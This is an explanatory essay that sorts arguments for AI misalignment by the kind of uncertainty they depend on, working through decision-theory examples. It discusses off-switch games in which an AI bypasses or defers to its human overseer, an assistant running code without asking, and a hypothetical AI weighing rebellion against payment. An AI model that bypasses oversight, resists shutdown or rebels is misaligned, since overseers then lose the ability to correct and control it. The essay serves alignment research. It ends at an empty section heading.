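# Which kinds of uncertainty arguments for AI misalignment depend on

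## Four kinds of uncertainty in decisions

AI misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does, or is disposed to do, and what its designer values. The designer is the person or body that sets the system's objective and decides whether to deploy it. Misalignment is a failure of aim rather than skill. A delivery robot that drops a cup because its grip is weak is incompetent, but one that pours the coffee away because it is scored only on cups returned empty is misaligned. Researchers have given many arguments that advanced AI systems will be misaligned, and most of these arguments depend on someone not knowing something. For instance, a designer may write down the wrong goal, or a supervisor may approve bad work because they cannot see the flaw.

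Such gaps in knowledge differ in kind, and the theory of decision making under uncertainty has names for the differences. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in *Algorithms for Decision Making*, a textbook, list four:

- outcome uncertainty: the agent cannot be sure what its action will lead to;
- model uncertainty: the agent is unsure whether its model of the problem is right;
- state uncertainty: the agent does not know exactly how things stand around it at present;
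- interaction uncertainty: the agent does not know what others acting in the same setting will do.

An agent here is anything that acts based on observations, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. The textbook introduces the list with "including", and one could dispute whether the four kinds are complete or clearly separate.

### Markov decision processes and chance

The standard model of a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which dates from the 1950s. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The name comes from the Markov assumption that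 the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks actions from what it has observed. In an MDP the agent sees the state, so the policy can simply assign an action to each state, and its value from state s is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

U(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) U(s′), summed over all next states s′.

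An optimal policy has the highest such value from every state.

*Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, uses a robot that carries coffee through a building as its running example. Suppose that such a robot can reach an office by a short polished corridor, which takes one minute, or a long carpeted one, which takes three. It earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 point per minute, and loses 20 points for a spill, which ends the trip. It slips and spills with probability 0.05 on the polished floor and never slips on carpet. The task is short enough to ignore discounting. The carpeted route is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 points, and the polished route is worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 7.5. The optimal policy therefore takes the polished route, even though the robot spills the coffee on about one trip in twenty.

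Those spills come from outcome uncertainty alone. The robot knows the layout, the odds and its own position, and it chooses correctly by its reward function, but some trips still go badly. Knowing more about these rules would not help. The designer could reduce spills only by changing the problem, say with rubber wheels, or by accepting slower deliveries. The correct choice does depend on the odds. The two routes are equally good when the probability of a slip is one in fifteen, and the carpet route is better when the probability is higher.

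### Unknown rules, unseen facts and other agents

In a new building, the robot does not know how slippery the floor is. This is model uncertainty about transitions. If the true probability of a slip is 0.10, the polished corridor is worth only 6 points and the robot should take the carpet. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their own actions, deals with such problems. The robot has to balance exploration (trying the polished corridor to see how often it slips) against exploitation (using what it has already learned).

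Not knowing what a customer wants is also model uncertainty, because the book defines the model as having two parts, transitions and reward, and says that either may be unknown. In *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World*, a 2022 Stanford HAI interview about the book, Kochenderfer described the model as our conception of how the world works, which could suggest that it covers only things like maps and floors. But the reward matters too. If the slip probability is again 0.05 and a spill really loses the customer 60 points, the polished corridor is worth 5.5 to the customer, and the carpet is again the better choice.

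A mistake about the floor and a mistake about the customer can thus produce the same bad decision, but the mistake about the customer is harder to correct. The textbook's learner receives a reward after each action and can estimate the reward function from experience, which works if the reward is the right one. If a robot's designer has typed in 20 where the customer would say 60, the robot will receive the wrong reward on every trip, and more trips will make its estimate of that reward more precise without correcting the designer's mistake.

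State uncertainty needs a further ingredient, an observation function O(o | a, s′), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. An MDP with this addition is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent no longer sees the state and instead keeps a belief b, a probability for each possible state, which it revises after every action and observation:

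b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all earlier states s.

Suppose that cleaners leave the polished floor wet on one day in five, and that the robot slips with probability 0.5 when it is wet and 0.05 when it is dry. A faulty moisture sensor reads "dry" on 90% of dry days but also on 20% of wet ones. After a "dry" reading, the probability that the floor is wet is 0.04/0.76, or about 5%. This possibility raises the overall chance of a slip to about 7.4% and lowers the value of the polished corridor to about 6.8 points, which makes the carpet the better choice. In this version, the robot knows every rule of its problem, including how often the sensor errs, but doesn't know whether the floor is wet today.

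Finally, suppose the floor is dry and another department runs a second robot. The polished corridor is narrow, and if the robots meet there, each loses five minutes backing out. The corridor is now worth 7.5 − 5q points, where q is the probability that the other robot is in it, so it beats the carpet only if q is below 0.1. The formal model is a Markov game, in which transitions depend on the actions of all the agents together and each agent has its own reward function. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that if the policies of the other agents are fixed, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, so a robot that knew q could calculate which route is better. But the second robot may be making the same calculation, and if each expects the other to take the carpet, both enter the corridor. The game has two Nash equilibria (arrangements in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone) that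 send the robots different ways, and the floor plan doesn't determine which robot gets the short route. If the robots also have imperfect sensors, the model becomes a partially observable Markov game.

Other accounts make similar distinctions. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* treats uncertainty from sensing, uncertainty about effects, the need to learn and the number of agents as separate dimensions of an agent's design. It uses the word "uncertainty" only for sensing and effects, so readers have to check what the word includes in each textbook.

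### Whose uncertainty

The textbook definitions take the standpoint of a single agent, the one making the decision. An argument about misalignment also involves the AI's designer, usually an overseer (the person or system that judges, corrects or switches off the AI), and possibly other agents. Each of them can be ignorant of something that another knows.

The designer underestimated how much the customer minds spills by a factor of three, but the robot has no doubt about the number 20 in its reward function. In a different case, the robot may register every spill with a tilt sensor while the building manager who reviews its work sees only delivery times. The manager then has state uncertainty and the robot has none. A better sensor on the robot would not help the manager unless the manager could see its readings.

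| Kind of uncertainty | What the robot may not know | What its overseer may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the next trip will end in a spill | Whether the next trip will end in a spill |
| Model | How slippery the polished floor is | How much the customer minds a spill |
| State | Whether the floor is wet now | Whether the robot has already spilled a cup |
| Interaction | Which way the second robot will go | Which way the robot will go when nobody is checking |

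The entries for outcome uncertainty are identical because this kind of chance remains even for someone who knows the situation in full. In the bottom-right entry, the other agent is the robot itself. This is how an overseer sees an AI system, and much of the literature on misalignment is written from this point of view. Labeling an argument "state uncertainty" is therefore incomplete without saying who is uncertain.

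### Uncertainty that an agent allows for, and error that it does not

A robot that does not know whether the slip probability is 0.05 or 0.10 has model uncertainty, and it can allow for this by considering both figures. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe robust dynamic programming, which picks the action whose worst result across a set of candidate models is best. Here the worst result is 6 points for the polished corridor and 7 for the carpet, so the robot takes the carpet.

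A robot that is sure the figure is 0.05 when it is actually 0.10 expects 7.5 points a trip, gets 6, and has no reason to be careful. This is model misspecification, which means acting on a model of the world, of people or of the goal that differs from the truth, without allowing for the difference. The robust method does not protect against this if the true figure is missing from the set of candidates.

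Misspecification can also affect beliefs about the state. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two robots with noisy sensors. One assumes its sensor is always correct and may sooner or later make a disastrous decision, while the other treats each reading as limited evidence. In the wet-floor example, given the same "dry" reading from the same sensor, the first robot would take the polished corridor and the second would go round.

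More data does not always expose such an error. An exercise in Kochenderfer and colleagues describes a self-driving car that waits at a traffic light while its software keeps updating its belief about the car's location. The belief narrows until nearly all the probability is on one location. If the software's model is slightly off, that location may be wrong, and new observations may not fit it once the car moves again. The suggested remedy is to keep the uncertainty in the belief above a set minimum.

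Not every error does harm, either. The same textbook tests an aircraft collision-avoidance policy optimised on the assumption that the aircraft can change its vertical speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. When the true limit is 0.25, the policy performs poorly in some situations, because the aircraft takes longer to reach the climb or descent it needs. When the true limit is 1.25, the aircraft is slightly safer than planned. To argue that a wrong model will lead to failure, one therefore has to show that the error will be in a harmful direction and large enough to matter.

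### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

Machine learning researchers more often use two categories. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability that more data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce. Badings and colleagues illustrate both with a car. The same push on the accelerator produces a slightly different speed each time, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the engineers know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty about the mass is epistemic, because weighing the car would reduce it.

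The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still in everyday use. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) divides the entropy of a model's prediction, which measures how spread out the prediction is, into two terms. The aleatoric term is the entropy that would remain on average if the model's parameters were known. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is how much knowing the parameters would reduce the entropy on average.

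Outcome uncertainty corresponds to the aleatoric category and model uncertainty to the epistemic one. An unknown slip rate is a mixture, because it is a lack of knowledge about a chance process. State uncertainty also has elements of both. Badings and colleagues class measurement noise as aleatoric, but a second look could settle whether the floor is wet now. Interaction uncertainty has no obvious place in the scheme, and Badings and colleagues handle it separately. Their family of models extends the MDP with partial observability, adversaries and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Together these models come close to covering the textbook's four kinds, except that the uncertain models allow for unknown probabilities but not an unknown reward.

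Several authors doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are stable categories. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of the problem. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the two-category view and proposes to replace it. *Position* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each completely certain of its own answer. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many models are left.

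The two categories are also too coarse for sorting arguments about misalignment. A wrong goal and a hidden fact both count as lack of knowledge, but they need different remedies. Asking the customer what she wants can help correct a wrong goal, but it will not dry the floor or repair the sensor.

### What counts as an argument for misalignment

An argument for misalignment, as the term is used here, has premises about a system and its setting, a mechanism that leads from those premises to some behaviour, and a predicted failure specific enough that one could tell whether it had happened. The coffee robot is a small example. The premises are that the designer deducts 20 points for a spill, that the customer would deduct 60, and that the robot follows whichever policy scores highest on the designer's figures. The mechanism is optimisation. The robot takes the polished corridor because it scores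 7.5 on those figures and the alternative scores 7. The predicted failure is that on every trip the customer gets a route worth 5.5 on the customer's own figures when one worth 7 was available.

An occasional spill by a robot whose figures are all correct does not qualify, since nothing about its aim is wrong. Nor does the remark alone that nobody fully understands how large neural networks work, which may be a good premise but doesn't explain how a failure would happen. Published arguments are seldom as simple as the robot example, and many mention several gaps in knowledge while needing only one of them. The removal test is a way to find out which one. We suppose that one missing piece of knowledge is supplied, keep everything else the same, and check whether the failure still follows.

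## How to test which uncertainty an argument needs

An analyst can carry out the removal test in five steps:

1. Write the argument as a decision problem. List the parties, the actions open to each, the order in which they move, the payoffs, and the behaviour that counts as the failure.
2. Write down what each party knows when it acts, and what it does not know.
3. Supply one missing piece of knowledge to one party. Leave the payoffs, the actions, the odds and everyone else's knowledge as they were, and work out afresh what each party would do.
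4. Record whether the failure vanishes, shrinks, stays the same or grows.
5. Do the same for every other gap in knowledge, and then for pairs of gaps.

The information supplied in step 3 depends on the kind of uncertainty. For outcome uncertainty, the party learns in advance how a chance event will turn out. For model uncertainty, it learns the true odds or payoffs. For state uncertainty, it learns the present facts. For interaction uncertainty, it learns what the other agents will do.

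The result of step 4 determines the uncertainty's role in the argument. An uncertainty is *needed* if removing it eliminates the failure, *aggravating* if removing it makes the failure rarer or less severe, *irrelevant* if removing it changes nothing, and *protective* if removing it makes the failure worse or introduces it.

Some arguments need two uncertainties, and removing either one stops the failure. In the coffee example, the designer has set the penalty for a spill too low. If the designer learns the customer's figure and enters it, the robot takes the carpet and the failure doesn't occur, so the argument needs the designer's ignorance. It also needs the robot's inability to foresee a slip. A robot that knew before each trip whether it would slip on the polished floor would take the carpet when it was going to slip and the short corridor otherwise, which is the best choice on both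 the designer's figures and the customer's.

Testing pairs of errors matters because either error may be enough to cause the failure on its own. Suppose the designer has entered the wrong penalty, and a slip probability of 0.02 when the true figure is 0.05. The polished corridor scores 7.5 on the robot's figures if only the probability is corrected, and 7.6 if only the penalty is corrected. Both scores still beat the carpet's 7. If both errors are corrected, the corridor scores 5.5 and the robot takes the carpet instead. An analyst who tested each error alone would conclude that neither matters, although the failure needs at least one of them.

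### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a protective uncertainty. It examines when an AI would let people switch it off. An AI with almost any goal will do worse at that goal if someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to disable the switch.

The game has a human and a robot. The robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it does not know how much utility, U, a certain action would bring her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to defer is

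Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs.

A rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice immediately or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because 60% of the time Alice agrees to a booking worth 30 on average, and otherwise she refuses and gets 0. The difference of 8 is the average loss her refusals prevent.

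Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The proof relies on her decision carrying information about U. If the switch went off at random, deferring would never beat the better of acting and shutting down.

Now suppose Rob knows exactly what the hotel is worth to Alice. She would make the same choice as Rob, so asking her only ties with his best alternative. Small changes to the game can break the tie. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) changed the game so that the robot learns the human's utility from her past choices, and worked out all four combinations of a certain or uncertain robot with a rational or error-prone human.

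| | Rational human | Human who sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot certain of her utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Robot uncertain of her utility | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best only if the robot is uncertain enough, given her errors |

They found that if sending messages carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's wishes never defers to her, even if she is rational. So if the failure is that the robot bypasses the human, the robot's uncertainty about her wishes protects against it.

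In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculated how uncertain the robot must be to defer to a human who makes mistakes. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), so a larger β means more mistakes. The robot defers exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If β = 10, the human would allow an action worth −10 to her about 27% of the time. If μ is also 10, the robot defers when σ = 20, because the limit is then 20, but acts without her when σ = 10, because the limit falls to 5.

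Bypassing a human is sometimes acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their calculations also showed that giving a robot more uncertainty than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but, past a certain point, made it less useful.

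Removing uncertainty is also different from supplying knowledge. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in which the robot had to infer the human's utility from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, although it had too little data to learn her exact utility. That robot was acting on a misspecified model, whereas the removal test gives the robot the truth.

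### The File Deletion Game

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in a footnote that in general the two may have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) works out what can happen when each sees something the other does not.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The code for the job is either "legacy" code, which works only on version 1.0, or "modern" code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant can see which it is. The four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, drop it, or ask her whether to run it. Dropping the code pays 0 and running it pays both parties the following:

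| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one fails without doing much damage.

Suppose the assistant always asks. The human then learns nothing about the code from its question and has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

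The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. If it asked about legacy code, the human would refuse in the case worth 3 and agree in the case worth −1. Running the code without asking gets both payoffs, which raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. The best joint policy therefore has the assistant decide alone half the time, even though the human is rational and the assistant has the same payoffs as she does.

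To apply the removal test, take the failure to be that the assistant settles the matter without asking.

| Knowledge supplied | Best policy for the assistant | Expected payoff | Failure to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs legacy code, asks about modern code | 7/4 | Occurs in half of cases |
| Human also sees the code type | Always asks | 2 | Vanishes |
| Assistant also sees the version | Has no need to ask | 2 | Grows |
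| Both see everything | Asking and deciding alone tie | 2 | Brings no gain |

A human who sees everything agrees only in the cases worth 3 and 5, so the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Asking about legacy code is now worth 1.5 on average, against 1 for running it unasked, so the assistant always defers. The argument therefore depends on the human's state uncertainty about the code. The assistant's state uncertainty about the version is protective, because an assistant that sees both facts can pick out the good cases without asking.

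Taking knowledge away is also a useful test. If the assistant could not see the code type either, the human would know as little as before, but the assistant would always ask, for a payoff of 1. Her ignorance therefore leads to the failure only when the assistant knows what she does not. Garber and colleagues point out that the original game could not have shown this, because only the robot lacks information in that game.

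Uncertainty about the other party's behaviour does not matter here. In the best joint policy, the human could infer from the assistant's question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores the assistant's policy and goes only by what she sees. In this game she would still refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the assistant's best response would still be to run legacy code without asking. The assistant also has no uncertainty about the goal, since it already has the right payoffs.

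These labels depend on how failure is defined, so the definition needs to stay the same throughout the test. Suppose failure instead meant that the assistant runs code a fully informed human would have stopped. This happens in one case in four, when legacy code meets version 2.0. Either telling the human the code type or telling the assistant the version would prevent it, so under this definition the failure depends on both uncertainties.

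On the payoffs in the table, the assistant's behaviour is not a failure, since it gives the human the highest payoff available. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so a policy that maximises it may still be undesirable. But this adds a premise about a wrongly specified goal. The split in information explains why the assistant does not ask, and a further argument is needed to show that this is bad.

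### Proposition 4.3 and its assumptions

The File Deletion Game is one example, but part of the pattern is general. Garber and colleagues call a party's observations redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the other party's observations already reveal. Their Proposition 4.3 has two halves:

- If the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always defers.
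- If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never defers.

This holds even if neither party sees the whole state, as long as one of them knows at least as much as the other. The proof is easiest to see when the AI can work out exactly what the human has observed. Given any optimal pair of policies, the AI can predict how she would answer each question, so it can do alone whatever the two of them would have done together, for the same payoff. When the human knows everything the AI has observed, she can make the decision for both of them in the same way.

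The proposition establishes only that such an optimal pair exists, so other pairs may be equally good. It also covers only the extremes. Between them, the AI does not always defer more to a human who knows more, and Garber and colleagues give a game in which the AI asks a better-informed human less often.

The model assumes that the human and the AI share the same payoffs, that asking is free, that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that both understand the structure of the game. Several of these assumptions favour deference. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examined the single round, the rational human and the free feedback in the earlier framework. They showed that minor changes can produce an AI that does not defer. The File Deletion Game is persuasive partly because the failure appears even under assumptions that favour deference.

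The human's ignorance of the code type is needed only under the same assumptions, because nothing else in the problem as written gives the assistant a reason to act alone. If asking questions carried a large penalty, or the human were careless, the assistant might bypass her even if she saw everything. A result of the removal test therefore applies to one argument with its premises, and does not rule out other causes of the behaviour.

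### Common mistakes in using the test

A test can easily change two things at once, because getting information usually takes effort. Suppose the human in the File Deletion Game learns the code type by reading the code, and this lowers the payoff from each question by 0.6 points. Asking about legacy code is then worth 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 points, less than the 1 point from running it without asking, so the assistant still acts alone. Without that reduction the failure disappears, so this result doesn't show that the human's ignorance was irrelevant.

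Two changes can also hide each other's effects, so single removals come before pairs. In the off-switch game, suppose an analyst starts with an uncertain robot and an error-prone human, then makes the robot certain and the human rational in a single step. Deferring to the human is then at least as good for the robot as any other option. But if the analyst had only made the robot certain, the robot would have bypassed the human.

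Another mistake is to remove the AI's uncertainty when the overseer's is the one that matters. In the File Deletion Game, using better sensors to tell the assistant the version raises the payoff to 2, but it also removes the assistant's last reason to ask. Anyone who tried only this, instead of letting the human see more, would wrongly conclude that the failure to ask does not depend on state uncertainty.

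Removing only part of an uncertainty can also mislead. Suppose the human sees the code type with probability p, and the assistant cannot tell when she does. Always asking is then worth 1 + p, while running legacy code without asking is still worth 7/4, so the assistant changes its policy only when p is above 3/4. In a trial where she saw the code type half the time, the assistant would defer no more than before, even though the argument depends on her ignorance.

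Finally, an aggravating uncertainty can pass for a needed one. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Rob is now 90% sure that she will like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her reply always matches her wishes. Now suppose that a fraction ε of replies are misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she isn't honest with herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better to book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. (In the first hotel example, where Rob was much less sure what she wanted, the same calculation puts the limit at about 31%. Neth's conclusion is that deference comes to depend on the AI's prior beliefs.)

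With ε at 2%, Rob never asks. If it learns in advance whether each reply will be misleading, it asks in the 98% of cases where the reply will be truthful. In the other 2%, it still books without asking, because a misleading reply would probably block a hotel that Alice wants. Rob's ignorance of which replies are misleading is therefore aggravating, since it makthe failure more common but the failure can occur without it. Preventing the remaining failures would require making the replies themselves reliable.

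## Arguments that need chance in outcomes

Some predicted failures depend on how a chance event turns out, even when everyone knows the odds. To apply the removal test to these failures, we reveal the outcome in advance.

### Rare accidents over many actions

If each action an AI agent takes has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in a million actions is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Widely used AI systems take far more actions than that, so by this argument we should expect disasters even from very reliable systems.

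If the operator knew in advance which actions would go wrong, she would cancel them and prevent any disaster, so the argument depends on uncertainty about outcomes. If she knew only the exact failure rate and still thought the system worth running, she would run it and a disaster could still happen.

On its own, though, this is not an argument for misalignment, just as the coffee robot's occasional spills were not. The argument needs a further premise, for instance that the agent's objective penalizes disasters too little.

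The designer may also be wrong about the rate, which is model uncertainty. After 10,000 tests without a failure, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million actions would produce about 300 failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries set target probabilities for catastrophic failures. To keep the chance of any disaster in a million actions to 1%, a designer would need a rate of about one in 100 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

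The 63% figure also assumes that failures are independent. If there were instead a one-in-a-million chance that the software had a flaw that made every action fail, the expected number of failures would still be one, but the chance of any failure would be one in a million. A single trial run would expose the flaw. Real software often falls between these two cases. For example, an agent may fail whenever it receives an unusual input that appears once in a million requests. These failures look random to the operator, but an engineer who knew the trigger could predict every one and fix the cause.

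### Gambles that people would refuse

A second worry is that an AI that maximises expected value will take risks that horrify people. The standard example involves a human. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total welfare they produce. In the key passage, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), he said that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried's caveat was that the two Earths must not interact, since otherwise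 a second one might not double the value.

An agent that maximises the expected number of Earths always plays, because each round multiplies that number by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but there is a 99.88% chance that no Earths remain and a 0.12% chance that there are 1,024.

The failure needs chance, because an agent that could foresee how each round would end would play only the winning ones. It also needs a mistake about values. If the designers think a second Earth would add only 90% as much value as the first, a round is worth 0.51 × 1.9 = 0.97 to them, less than the 1 they already have, so an agent with their values would refuse to play. The same holds for any figure below about 96%. If the designers valued every Earth equally, the agent would be doing what they wanted, even if others thought it reckless.

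The failure requires both chance and the mistake, but designers can correct only the mistake. It therefore makes more sense to treat the argument as one about a wrongly specified attitude to risk. An agent that maximises expected utility need not gamble with Earths or dollars, because its utility function can give each additional one less weight.

That answer works less well when the stakes are utility. If each round has a 51% chance of doubling utility, one more round always looks worthwhile, yet an agent that never stops is certain to lose everything. *Triple or nothing paradox*, an online discussion of a similar game, considers bounded utility as a way out, since outcomes then cannot keep getting twice as good forever. But a bound creates problems too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless,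 timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A designer who wants an AI to refuse Cowen's game must therefore decide which other odd choices to accept.

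Recent language models tend towards risk neutrality when the stakes are small. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent when the sure amount is 10. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which is as close to 10 as a test in whole tokens can show. Mikaelson and colleagues think the likely reason is that newer models calculate the expected value and follow it.

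The pattern does not always hold. When the expected value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk-neutral to accepting about 8% less than that value in place of the gamble, and Claude Opus 5 went from accepting about 5% less to about 15% less. Claude Opus 5 was also more cautious with a person's tokens than with its own, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated both the same. All of these bets had even odds, so the results may not apply to a small chance of catastrophe, which is the case that matters most here.

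### Risk-averse objectives

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources, as a protection in case they turn out to have the wrong goals. Its preferred utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and a larger α means more aversion to risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Utility never rises above 1, however large the prize.

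Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion against humans has a 50% chance of success, and would bring it vast wealth if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half of that wealth to cooperate. Now suppose the AI is risk-averse, with utility 1 − e^(−αx) from x dollars and α = 0.01, and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, which is true for any payment of $394 or more.

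Under the removal test, uncertainty about whether a rebellion would succeed is protective for the risk-averse AI but aggravating for a risk-neutral one. The risk-averse AI takes the $394 when it doesn't know the outcome, but if it knew in advance, it would rebel in the half of cases where it would win. A risk-neutral AI with the same offer would rebel every time without that knowledge and half the time with it. Forethought accepts that small payments would not restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning.

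Too much risk aversion is also a problem. Given a choice between the 51% chance of $394 and a 99% chance of stealing $10, an AI with α = 0.01 cooperates, but one with α = 1 steals.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil this attitude in four open-weight models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including the formula with α = 0.01, and trained each model to behave as if the description were in its prompt. An agent with this α values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. The two Gemma models learned the attitude almost as well as copies that had the description in their prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions.

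Training can evidently change a model's attitude to risk, but not yet very precisely. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions made the risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard questions. On Gemma, though, the directly trained models did as well or better. Training also made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and it left the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

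### Erratic failures and error-incoherence

Many accounts of AI risk assume an AI that consistently pursues a wrong objective. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described another possibility, in which a capable AI is a "hot mess" whose actions serve no consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, released in January 2026, turned this into something measurable. They ran the same model on the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

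error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

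For multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated bias and variance from the model's answer probabilities. The average answer is the normalised geometric mean of the model's answer distributions. Bias² measures how far the correct answer is from this mean, and variance measures how far the individual distributions are from it. Both use Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

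The tasks included software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that several newer generations have since overtaken.

Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose on every task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The explanation could still have little to do with the models, since a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to support more of the available answers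 than a short one.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

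### Randomness in the world and in the AI

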